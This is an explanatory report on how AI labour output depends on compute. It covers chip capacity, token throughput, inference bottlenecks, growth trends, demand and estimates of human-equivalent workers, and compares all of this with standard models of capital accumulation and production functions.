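# How AI labour output depends on compute, and how this compares with capital accumulation

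## What AI labour, compute and capital mean

AI labour is the cognitive work that artificial intelligence systems do when they run, such as writing software, answering customers, summarising documents or planning a journey. The systems run on computer chips, so an organisation can get more of this work by buying more chips. A company can double its number of chips within a year, which is faster than a country can double its human workforce.

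The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that US employment will grow by 3.5 per cent in a decade, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035. Employment is growing faster in poorer countries, but still slowly: Lennon (2026), in *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, reports projected annual job growth of 3.1 per cent in low-income countries. OpenAI's computing capacity, by contrast, roughly tripled in each of the last two years. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, gives 0.2 gigawatts for 2023, 0.6 for 2024 and about 1.9 for 2025, measuring capacity by the electricity supplied to the chips.

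This comparison somewhat overstates how easily compute can grow relative to a workforce. A single company can also double its staff by hiring people away from other companies, and OpenAI rents chips that someone else might have used. A national workforce is better compared with the total stock of AI chips, which grows more slowly than OpenAI's share but still very fast. *Data Insights*, a series from the AI trends research group Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) points out that when hardware is scarce, it caps the number of requests providers can serve, whatever their budgets.

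### Compute and the work it yields

Compute here means the number of operations per second that a set of installed chips can perform. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) mostly use the word for all the chips, software and infrastructure that AI needs, and they note that other writers mean the chips alone. The first definition works best for counting. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts every kind of chip into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, which is rated at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second.

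Compute is a stock that an owner can count on a given day, including any chips that are idle. It is measured per second because it describes what the equipment is able to do, much as a rating in megawatts describes a power station. The computation that the chips actually perform in a month is a flow, like the electricity that the station generates, and it depends on how many hours they run and how well the software keeps them busy.

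AI labour is a flow too, and the most useful unit for it is the human working time it would replace. If an AI system drafts a contract that would have taken a lawyer six hours, it has done six hours of AI labour, whether it ran for six minutes or all night. A human-equivalent worker is the amount of running AI that does what one person does in a working day, on tasks AI can perform. Because the definition covers only those tasks, even a million human-equivalent workers may be unable to do physical work such as bricklaying.

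Before chips can do any such work, somebody has to make a model to run on them. Training is the computation used to make the model. A program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. Inference is the computation used to run the finished model. A developer trains each model once and can then load copies onto as many suitable chips as it has, but every new piece of work requires more inference. A company with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between training and inference.

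Bengio and colleagues illustrate inference with a person who asks an AI system to plan a trip. Suppose a family asks an agent to book a long weekend in Lisbon. An agent is a running copy of a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools. The model receives the request as tokens, which are units of text somewhat shorter than a word, and produces tokens in reply. Some of these form a command to a flight-search service. Software around the model, known as scaffolding, sends the command and returns the results as more tokens. The cheapest flight lands after the hotel's reception closes, so the agent searches again, compares prices, books, and writes an itinerary.

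The model may have processed many thousands of tokens to produce the one page the family reads, and each token took computation. If the parents would otherwise have spent an evening on the job, the agent has done an evening's labour. If a thousand other families ask at the same moment, the company runs more copies of the same model rather than training new ones.

### Machines, investment and wear

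Physical capital is the produced equipment and structures that people use in production, such as lathes, lorries, warehouses and chips. "Non-compute capital" means all physical capital except chips.

Take a furniture workshop with five carpenters and ten machines. Its capital-to-labour ratio, the amount of capital available per unit of labour, is two machines per carpenter. One machine in ten wears out each year, which makes the depreciation rate 10 per cent. If the owner buys one new machine a year, her investment only makes good the loss and the stock stays at ten. If she buys three, she ends the year with twelve, and the ratio rises to 2.4. That is capital accumulation: investment in excess of depreciation. If she then hires a sixth carpenter, the ratio drops back to two, although the workshop is now bigger. In symbols, with K for the capital stock, I for investment and δ for the depreciation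 rate,

K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K(this year) + I.

Depreciation includes obsolescence as well as wear, and obsolescence matters a lot for chips because a newer chip can do the same work more cheaply. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* therefore compares AI hardware to expensive factory machinery that loses value quickly, and judges it by the total number of tokens it produces before it becomes obsolete. By that standard, a chip left unused for its first year loses some of its most valuable working time.

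### From inputs to output

Economists describe how inputs turn into output with a production function,

Y = F(K, L),

where Y is output, K capital and L labour. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of what growth theory implies for AI, make the usual assumption of constant returns to scale: if all inputs double, output doubles. Their justification is that a second earth, with the same people and the same machines, would presumably produce as much as the first. Note that this argument doubles everything, land and minerals included. Twice the people and machines on the same land may well produce less than twice as much.

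When only one input increases, each extra unit eventually adds less output than the one before, a pattern called diminishing returns. An eleventh machine helps the five carpenters, but a fortieth would mostly sit unused. The extra output from one more unit of an input is its marginal product, which determines what the input earns in a competitive market. If a carpenter adds €200 a day to a workshop's output and her employer pays her €150, a rival can profitably offer €160, and the bidding stops only near €200. In the same way, the rental price of a machine depends on how much output one more machine adds. Under constant returns, wages and rentals set this way add up exactly to total output, so output can be divided into a labour share and a capital share.

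The Cobb-Douglas function is the most common way to put numbers on this. With a capital share of one third, which Trammell and Korinek give as the rough historical figure for developed countries, it reads

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3),

where A stands for the general level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26 per cent, doubling labour alone raises it by 59 per cent, and doubling both doubles it. When only capital doubles, the wage also rises by 26 per cent, because each worker has more to work with, while the return on each unit of capital falls by 37 per cent.

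Behind the Cobb-Douglas form lies a particular assumption about how easily capital can stand in for labour. The measure of this is the elasticity of substitution, σ. Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of using capital. Firms respond by using more capital per worker, and σ is the percentage by which they raise that ratio:

σ = (percentage change in K/L) ÷ (percentage change in w/r),

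with w for the wage and r for the rental price of capital. Cobb-Douglas fixes σ at 1. The more general form, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES), allows any value:

Y = A × [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is a weight between 0 and 1. As σ approaches 1, this turns into the Cobb-Douglas function. At σ = 0 the inputs are like left and right shoes, an example that Trammell and Korinek use: more of one is worthless without more of the other. When σ is infinite, one input can replace the other at a fixed rate without limit.

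How much this matters depends on how unevenly the inputs grow. In the table, K, L and Y all start at 1, a is one third, and capital increases while labour and technology stay fixed.

| σ | Output if capital doubles | Output if capital grows 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 1.26 | 4.64 |
| 2 | 1.30 | 16.0 |
| infinite | 1.33 | 34.0 |

Except in the shoe example, doubling capital once has a similar effect on output in each case, but a hundredfold increase has very different effects. When σ is 0.5, labour becomes the limit and output can never pass 1.5, however much capital is added. When σ is above 1, output has no such ceiling. An input that becomes more plentiful also earns a smaller share of income if σ is below 1, and a larger share if σ is above 1. Trammell and Korinek observe that food and other goods replace each other poorly, so people spent a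 larger part of their income on food when it was scarce. Factory goods easily replace handmade ones, so spending moved towards factory goods as they became abundant.

The shorter rewrite of the survey, Trammell and Korinek's *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), puts σ between capital and labour today at no more than 1. That figure reflects machines that still need people to work with them, so it may not apply to AI. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also cites an old result that production processes which each allow no substitution (σ = 0) can add up to an economy that looks like σ = 1. A figure for the whole economy, in which K combines office blocks, lorries and chips, is therefore weak evidence about whether AI can replace a bookkeeper.

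### Capital that does the work of labour

A chip is capital in accounting terms. A company buys it, records it on the balance sheet and writes it down over a few years. But its output can replace a person's work. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls AI "synthetic labor" and notes that firms may own and accumulate it like capital, but that it performs tasks economists have traditionally classed as labour.

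Whether chips act as workers or as tools affects how much output grows and can determine whether wages rise or fall, so it matters whether they are counted as labour or capital. Suppose a country installs enough chips to do as much work as its entire human workforce, equally well. Counted as labour, they double L. In the Cobb-Douglas example, output rises by 59 per cent and the wage falls by 21 per cent, at least until other capital catches up. If the same spending had instead doubled the stock of ordinary equipment, output and wages would both have risen by 26 per cent.

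Economists model AI in different ways. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) treats AI as capital, but with its own stock and depreciation rate, separate from traditional capital. The model also includes two kinds of labour, cognitive and manual. It represents AI's similarity to labour through substitution. The paper assumes that AI replaces cognitive workers more easily than manual ones, and that traditional machines replace manual workers more easily than cognitive ones.

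In *Hardware and Software*, Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024) replace the division between labour and capital with one between hardware and software. Hardware performs physical action and includes machines, human muscle and compute, while software supplies the instructions and includes human thought and AI. Each needs the other, but within software an AI program can replace a thinking person. Because copying a program costs almost nothing, they expect software to expand to fill the available compute. This framework explains well why chips matter so much, but it fits awkwardly with official statistics. To apply it to US data, they had to split labour into manual and cognitive parts.

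An approach that goes back to the economist Robin Hanson leaves the familiar categories in place and lets capital move between them. As Trammell and Korinek set it out, a fraction z of the capital stock serves as equipment and the rest does the work of people, so that

total labour = H + θ × (1 − z) × K,

where H is the human workforce and θ is the number of workers that one unit of capital can replace. Applied to chips, θ is the number of human-equivalent workers per unit of compute capital, which researchers can at least try to measure. The formula also prevents double counting, since a given chip serves either as equipment or as labour at any one time. Of the three treatments it is the most convenient for following a chip from purchase to work: it is capital when the company buys it, and its output is labour when an agent does a job with it.

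It also shows that "how easily does AI substitute?" contains two questions. The first σ measures how easily AI labour substitutes for human labour, and the second measures how easily labour of both kinds substitutes for non-compute capital. One can be high while the other is low. For example, an AI programmer may replace a human programmer almost perfectly, even if neither can replace the laboratories, power lines and factories that their work depends on.

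Chips contribute to economic output through several steps, and losses can occur at each. Chips generate tokens, and agents use those tokens to produce finished work. Many agents working in parallel do more than one agent, though not necessarily in proportion to their number. Their work combines with human labour and non-compute capital to produce total output. Owners can spend part of the proceeds on more chips, as Friar says OpenAI does with its revenue.

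## How a stock of chips becomes a flow of tokens

A chip that runs a model has to fetch numbers from memory and do arithmetic on them. Its rating in operations per second covers only the arithmetic. While the chip generates text, its arithmetic units are often idle because the data has not arrived. A chip with twice the rating may therefore produce far fewer than twice as many tokens, and faster memory can raise output even if the rating stays the same.

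### Prefill and decoding

Inference begins with prefill, in which the chips process the whole input. In the example of the family's weekend in Lisbon, the input is the request, the agent's standing instructions and any search results. All these tokens exist before prefill starts, so the chips can process them in parallel. They fetch each weight from memory once and use it for thousands of tokens, so the speed of arithmetic usually determines how long prefill takes.

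The chips also compute two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for each input token. Attention, the operation that relates each token to the text before it, uses these lists when the chips process later tokens. Software stores the lists in memory as the KV cache. Without it, the chips would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token.

In the next stage, decoding, the chips generate the reply one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, they fetch the weights again, along with the KV cache, but do only one token's worth of arithmetic with them. The usual limit on decoding speed is therefore memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that can travel from memory to the arithmetic units.

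Providers generate more tokens each time the chips fetch the weights by batching, which means serving many users at once. The weights are the same for everybody, so the chips can fetch them once and generate the next token for every user in the batch. Each user still needs a separate KV cache, and a bigger batch makes everyone wait longer.

Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes tests of Vera Rubin NVL72, Nvidia's newest rack of 72 chips. The rack produced 804 tokens per second when handling five requests at a time and 48,929, or 61 times as many, when handling 1,536. But the speed for each user fell from 161 tokens per second to 32, and the first token took more than nine seconds for one request in ten. A rack's token rate therefore depends on how much delay its users will accept. Nexithon Technologies prefers to measure goodput,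 the number of requests per second that finish within set time limits. Past a certain load, goodput falls even while total token output is still rising.

Two software techniques make use of idle arithmetic units. With chunked prefill, the chips start processing the next batch's input while they wait for data to decode the current one. With speculative decoding, a small "draft" model proposes several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one pass. Each correct guess saves a pass through the main model's weights. Epoch AI's 2026 analysis *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that good speculative decoding triples decoding speed for a given batch. It doesn't speed up prefill, so total throughput rises by a factor of only 1.6 to 2, and it stops helping once arithmetic becomes the limit.

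### One rack, worked through

Epoch AI uses these mechanisms to estimate how many tokens the world's chips could produce. The model in the calculation is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion weights, and the hardware is the GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 chips from the Blackwell generation that preceded Rubin. The calculation rests on one simplifying rule. Arithmetic and data movement can go on at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the total:

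time = the larger of (arithmetic time, data-movement time).

Suppose B users each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. The times for the whole batch, in milliseconds, are roughly these:

| Stage | Arithmetic | Moving data |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 8,000 tokens | 1.0 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decoding, 1,000 tokens | 0.3 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

The 868 comes from the weights. At half a byte each, a trillion weights occupy 500 gigabytes. The rack can move 576 terabytes per second, so one pass through the weights takes 0.87 milliseconds, and the 1,000 passes needed for 1,000 output tokens take 868 milliseconds. This time is the same however many users share each pass. The 0.5 × B comes from the KV caches, which average about 280 megabytes per user. The chips also have to fetch these for every token.

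With 100 users, decoding involves 918 milliseconds of data movement and 30 milliseconds of arithmetic. If the rack only decoded, its arithmetic units would be idle about 97 per cent of the time, and doubling their speed would barely speed up decoding.

Chunked prefill fills some of that gap. Total arithmetic then comes to 1.3 × B, total data movement to about 869 + 0.5 × B, and

tokens per second = (B × 1,000) ÷ (the larger of the two, in seconds).

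The rack generates a total of about 109,000 tokens per second for 100 users and about 374,000 for 400. As B rises, arithmetic eventually takes longer than data movement. After that point, each additional user proportionally increases the time needed to process the batch, so the rack gains no throughput and each user's reply arrives more slowly. The rounded figures put the crossover at nearly 1,100 users. Epoch AI's more detailed calculation, which treats attention separately because it does not overlap as neatly with other work, puts it at about 870. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the crossover drops to about 130 users. Every token attends to all the tokens before it, so the arithmetic for attention grows with the square of the input's length, faster than the data movement does.

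With speculative decoding included, the theoretical rack produces a little over 600,000 tokens per second. Real racks lose time when chips exchange data and when software schedules work badly. To correct for this, Epoch AI fitted the model to 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, the previous version, from a public collection kept by the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, chips reached 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. With these corrections, the rack produces about 400,000 tokens per second.

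The 400,000 figure is an extrapolation. Before correction, the model overestimated the test results fivefold on average. The error was smaller at high throughput, but even the largest Kimi tests used far less hardware than a full rack. The figure for a newer Vera Rubin rack is much lower, at 48,929 tokens per second. The two numbers come from different set-ups, and Nexithon Technologies warns that a throughput figure means little without knowing the model, the number of simultaneous requests and the lengths of input and output. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat 400,000 as a typical working rate.

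At the end of 2025 the world had 1.9 million GB200 chips and 1.5 million of the later GB300, enough for about 47,000 racks. If each rack produced 400,000 tokens per second, together they would produce 19 billion. Epoch AI estimates that these chips can produce between 0.5 billion output tokens per second with inputs of 128,000 tokens and 20 billion with inputs of 8,000. Epoch AI's range is equivalent to between 150,000 and 7 million tokens per month for each person in the world.

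The range could be too low because it leaves out other chips, which make up about 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. But it could also be too high, because it assumes that every Blackwell chip does inference around the clock and none does training. The best commercial models are also probably larger than Kimi K2.6 and need more computation per token. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost 7.5 times as much per output token as Kimi K2.6, although Epoch AI attributes part of that gap to profit margin.

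### Why long agent contexts cost more

In that estimate, an input 16 times as long cuts output by a factor of 40. The chips have to process far more text for the same 1,000 tokens of output, and each token of that text takes more computation because of attention. Decoding also slows down, because the chips have to fetch the user's KV cache for every token they generate. If the cache grows in proportion to the context, it takes up more than 4 gigabytes for a user with 128,000 tokens.

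Agents routinely build up contexts like this. Suppose an agent repairs a program in 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens of commands, file contents and error messages, so that the context ends up holding 100,000 tokens. If the provider keeps the KV cache between steps, the chips process each token once. If it discards the cache after every step, they have to process 2,000 tokens, then 4,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 2.55 million.

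The cache takes up memory even while the agent is waiting for a test to finish. The fast memory attached to AI chips is scarce, and SemiAnalysis notes that long conversations use so much of it that providers have to move caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and bring them back efficiently. In an eight-hour test in November 2026, WEKA, which sells data storage, and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding sessions at a time on eight Nvidia B300 chips. According to Nexithon Technologies, the chips repeated 60 per cent of their prefill work when the caches had to fit in the chips' own memory. With a shared store of solid-state drives, the same chips produced 3.7 times as many output tokens per hour. WEKA has an interest in this result, but the mechanism is the same as in the example above.

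Caching also changes which resource runs out first. In Epoch AI's model, each request is a single turn, so every long input needs a full prefill, and arithmetic becomes the limit with relatively few users. An agent that can reuse its cache skips most of the prefill. Its remaining work is mainly decoding with a very large cache, which depends on memory. More generally, *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) finds that the ratio of arithmetic to memory that agents need varies a great deal with the task, the model's design and the serving software, so no single chip design suits all agents.

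Some limits lie outside the AI chips. Agents run tools on ordinary processors, and Swain (*Agentic AI could force a rethink of enterprise AI server design*, 2026) reports that researchers at Microsoft Azure and the University of Texas found bottlenecks between those processors and the AI chips. Agents also create uneven demand. When an agent splits a job among several sub-agents, their requests arrive in bursts, and SemiAnalysis finds that this lengthens the wait for the first token.

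### How fast capacity is growing

Growth figures for AI chips can describe either the total stock or the amount that buyers add each quarter. The table separates the two.

| What grew | Stock or additions | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of all AI chips | Stock | 3.3 times | From 2022, estimated in early 2026 |
| 8-bit computing power of all AI chips | Stock | 2.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |
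| Capacity of all AI chips to run agents | Stock | 4.6 times | Year to mid-2026 |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter | Additions | 2.5 times | From 2024 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The 2.6 in the second row is the growth in compute from the previous section. "8-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers that the chips multiply. The last row comes from Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), which covers only new chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, add that these quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

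The growth rates of the stock and of yearly additions are consistent with each other. If yearly additions are 1, 2.5 and 6.25 units, the stock goes from 1 to 3.5 to 9.75. Its yearly growth falls from 3.5-fold to 2.8-fold, and approaches 2.5-fold if additions keep growing at that rate. A stock that grew very fast in 2023 should therefore be slowing towards the growth rate of new sales, as it seems to be doing. The stock totals count chips sold, so they include chips in storage and chips that no longer work.

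Li's estimate in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with a score for each type of chip, the Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) bases that index on memory and communication between chips as well as operations per second. The index estimates how much of a fixed workload each chip can handle.

On this measure, the GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of the older H100 for agent work, although Nexithon Technologies reports that it performs only 2.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second. Part of the difference comes from how Nvidia connects the chips. Each chip in a rack that links 72 of them has about 1.9 times the capacity of essentially the same chip in a group of eight.

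Total capacity for agents can grow faster than total compute. Suppose a company owns 100 H100s and adds 40 GB300s. Its 8-bit compute doubles, from 100 H100-equivalents to 200, but its capacity for agents increases elevenfold, from 100 to 1,100. The effect was much smaller for the world's fleet, presumably because it already contained many newer chips when the year began. This one-time gain from replacing old chips will shrink as they become a smaller share of the fleet, unless each new generation brings another jump in memory and networking.

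Epoch AI's earlier analysis put growth in inference capacity lower, at 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and context length, with compute growing 3.4-fold and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. That estimate described a longer-run trend, and Epoch expected the slower-growing resource to limit growth eventually. The November figure covers a single year of agent work in which newer racks had a large advantage. Both figures are modelled estimates, not token counts, and 4.6-fold is probably too high to project far ahead.

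Rubin may bring another jump. Nvidia says that a Vera Rubin rack delivers up to 30 times as much throughput per megawatt as a GB300 rack on one coding workload, at 160 tokens per second per user. Comparing the racks at such a high speed favours the newer one if the older one can barely reach it. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales as of its quarter ending in July 2026, so the chips had little chance to affect the growth figures above.

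### Power and memory as limits on adding chips

Buyers can use new chips only if they have the electricity to run them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the stock of AI chips at more than 15 million H100-equivalents and estimated that the chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, before counting servers and cooling. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so computing power can grow faster than electricity supply. While OpenAI's electricity supply was tripling each year, its computing power grew about fourfold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate.

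For agents, the gain per watt can be much larger. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replays real coding sessions on a system to measure how many agents it can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives 61,400 agents per megawatt for GB300 racks, against 2,600 for the previous generation's H200. Judging by that test, an owner with a fixed power supply could serve over 20 times as many agents by replacing H200s with GB300s.

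Memory has been a bottleneck for longer. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* found that the arithmetic speed of chips doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years. Engineers call this gap the memory wall. The more recent estimate of 4.1-fold growth in total bandwidth, against 3.4-fold for compute, suggests that chip makers are now putting more effort into memory. Each chip then needs more high-bandwidth memory, so a shortage of it can limit AI capacity even when factories can make enough processors.

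### Demand, prices and rationing

Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than any of these measures of supply. Jing (2026), in *Zettabyte urges new standard for quality AI compute as demand surges*, reports that Google's monthly total rose from about 9.7 trillion tokens to more than 3.2 quadrillion in two years. The increase is 330-fold, or an average of 18-fold a year. Epoch AI puts growth over the latest year at around tenfold, both for Google and for all providers.

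Token counts are an imperfect measure of demand because they combine large models with small ones, and input with output. Google's count also includes search summaries, which users may never have asked for. Token prices fell over the period, so part of the growth is a response to lower prices rather than greater demand at the same price.

The totals alone do not show a shortage either. All providers together were processing about 5 billion tokens per second in early 2026. At eight input tokens for each output token, that means roughly 560 million output tokens per second, while Blackwell chips could in theory produce 20 billion at the same ratio. Even if demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4-fold, demand would take more than three years to catch up.

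Heavy use of AI agents could bring a shortage sooner. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which every software engineer who uses AI daily uses it as heavily as engineers at the most intensive companies. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, including about a million output tokens per person per day. Some engineers at Apple could reportedly spend $300 a day on AI, which would buy 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At those rates, the roughly 14 million engineers worldwide who use AI every day would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With contexts of 128,000 tokens, the Blackwell chips could supply only about 500 million per second.

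This is potential demand, and most engineers do not have a budget of $300 a day. Caching would also make long contexts cheaper than the estimate assumes. But later evidence points towards heavier use. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, was doubling roughly every month. These researchers have unusually easy access to the models, and no supply of chips could keep up with that rate for long. In November, Epoch AI's *AI chips* still described demand for chips as exceeding supply.

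A provider cannot add racks quickly, so when demand exceeds capacity it has to raise prices, limit use or let customers wait. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic cut quotas at peak hours and gave customers incentives to work at other times. This shifts some of the load to hours when chips would otherwise be less busy, so the same stock produces more tokens in a day.

Higher prices change who gets the largest models. A firm that earns thousands of dollars from a software repair can outbid someone who wants help planning a holiday, and Epoch AI expects everyday users to move to smaller models as large ones become more expensive. Those users may still get answers as good as before, because last year's level of performance can become cheap even while the latest models are scarce and expensive. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling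 faster than prices did for any other transformative technology, because developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less computation.

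## How many human workers a given amount of compute can match

Working out how many people a company's chips can match requires two numbers: how many tokens the chips can produce, and how many tokens an AI system uses to do what a person does in a working day. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, tried to estimate the second number using data on OpenAI from autumn 2025. Their central estimate was that OpenAI's chips could do the work of 7 million people, on tasks that AI can perform. Other ways of converting the same data give figures from about 100,000 to 80 million.

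The first step was to estimate how many tokens OpenAI's models handled each day. One method is to divide the number of operations OpenAI's chips could perform by the number each token required. OpenAI probably had the equivalent of 480,000 H100s available for inference, which could perform about 10^25 operations a day, allowing for idle arithmetic units. GPT-5, the company's main model at the time, probably took 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could process between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

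The other method estimates daily tokens from usage. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus another quarter for developers who connect their own programs to the model, that makes 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI, which published the article, gives a median estimate of about 19 trillion. Google's models were processing about 32 trillion tokens a day in July 2025, so the figure is at least plausible.

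### Three conversions of the same data

| Basis of comparison | One person's day | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens used on timed software tasks | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Operations in the human brain | 8.6 × 10^19 operations | 116,000 |

Epoch AI uses an estimate that people think at about 380 words per minute. Over eight hours, that is 182,000 words, or about 240,000 tokens. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 is worth the same as a token of human thought, which is hard to defend because GPT-5 can translate a page with far fewer tokens than a translator's thinking time would suggest, but needs far more on other tasks.

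Measuring finished work avoids that assumption. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI agents can do, times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. On a task that takes a person an hour, such as debugging a program, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens. That is 3 to 33 times as many tokens as a person would think in that hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens.

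Some older estimates don't use tokens. They divide compute by the computing power of a human brain, which Epoch AI takes to be 10^15 operations per second, or 8.6 × 10^19 a day. OpenAI's 10^25 operations a day would therefore match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but 7 million is only about 60 times 116,000. The calculation also counts 24 hours of brain activity per worker, while an employee works for eight. Counting only working hours, the same chips match about 350,000 people, which is 20 times smaller than 7 million.

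The brain-based method assumes that AI needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work. This assumption looks wrong for tasks that AI can already do. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-5 generates 240,000 tokens using as many operations as a brain performs in 24 to 144 seconds. The method made more sense when no AI system could do the work and researchers had no token counts to use instead.

Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million workers combines the thinking-speed and software-task methods. The 90 per cent range runs from 400,000 to about 300 million, a factor of about 750. The figure in the article's abstract is tens of millions of workers, which is within the range but above the median. Seven million is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer and about 0.2 per cent of the world labour force of 3.6 billion.

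### What the headcount leaves out

OpenAI was already using those 19 trillion tokens to serve its customers, so it could have used them for a workforce only by turning customers away. The 7 million figure is also not comparable to the headcount of a real company, because employees' jobs mix tasks that AI can do with tasks that it cannot.

The software tasks also make AI look more capable than it is, because an "hour" in this conversion is an hour of a newcomer's work on a clearly specified task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human timings are closest to those of someone new to the work, such as a recent hire, who takes longer than a professional who knows the project. The tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can score the result. Most jobs involve other people and results that are harder to judge, and METR found that agents did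 worse on messier tasks.

Agents also spend tokens on failed attempts. A METR (2026) review of performance measures describes correcting for this by dividing the cost of an attempt by its probability of success. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts on average, so the same compute matches half as many workers as it would if every attempt succeeded. This correction works only if somebody can easily recognise a success.

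Where checking takes human time, the loss can be larger. Suppose a report takes an analyst 60 minutes to write. If she instead spends 15 minutes checking an agent's draft of each report, and has to discard half the drafts and write those reports herself, she still spends 45 minutes per report on average. The agent writes half the reports but saves only a quarter of her time. METR notes that GDPval, a 2025 test of AI on professional work, counts expert review and rework in its comparisons of speed and cost.

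A headcount also doesn't show how fast each copy works. One copy generating 100 tokens per second around the clock produces 8.6 million tokens a day, enough to do the work of one to eleven people at METR's rates. Copies are slower when they operate ordinary desktop software. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a blog post from early 2026, reports that the best agent completed 72.7 per cent of tasks in OSWorld, a test of this skill, compared with 72.4 per cent for people. But agents needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

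Providers also have to leave some capacity idle to cope with peaks in demand, and the same post assumes they leave half. A human workforce has slack too, but these conversions count all eight hours of the working day as work.

### Estimates for the whole world

Another way to convert compute into labour is to compare prices. In the 2025 blog post *Compute as People*, Milkweed calculates that about $80 of model use in METR's tests did work that would take humans 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Running an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost twice that per hour, so half an hour on an H100 would match an hour of expert labour. Milkweed estimates that the world had 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, which could do as much work each hour as 8 million experts. The true figure may be higher, because part of the $6 is the AI company's profit margin rather than the cost of chip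 time.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* counts an agent that generates 100 tokens per second for 160 hours a month as one digital employee. It starts with 6 million chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200, assigns 60 per cent of them to inference, and assumes that each group of eight can support 15 agents, which gives 6.8 million digital employees in early 2026. Dividing AI companies' revenue by the cost of an agent gives 5 to 9 million, and the available electricity would support about 15 million.

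Both blog posts count workers who are busy at the same moment, whereas Epoch AI divides a full day's tokens by a person's working day. Chips can run 24 hours a day, three times as long as an eight-hour working day, if there is enough work at night. The blog posts' numbers should therefore be tripled to make them comparable with Epoch AI's.

According to Epoch AI, the world's Blackwell chips could produce 500 million output tokens per second with long contexts at the end of 2025. That is 43 trillion a day, enough to match 5 to 54 million human workers at 0.8 to 8 million tokens per worker per working day.

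| Estimate | Chips included | Date of the chips | Human-equivalent workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milkweed, three shifts | All, as 4 million H100-equivalents | End of 2024 | 24 million |
| Denain and colleagues | OpenAI's inference chips | Autumn 2025 | 7 million |
| Long-context token supply at METR's rates | GB200 and GB300 | End of 2025 | 5 to 54 million |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, three shifts | 60 per cent of all AI chips | Early 2026 | 20 million |

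These figures agree less closely than they seem to, because OpenAI owned or rented only a small part of the world's chips. Epoch AI's estimate per chip is about two and a half times as high as either blog post's, but that difference is small compared with the 750-fold range of Epoch AI's estimate.

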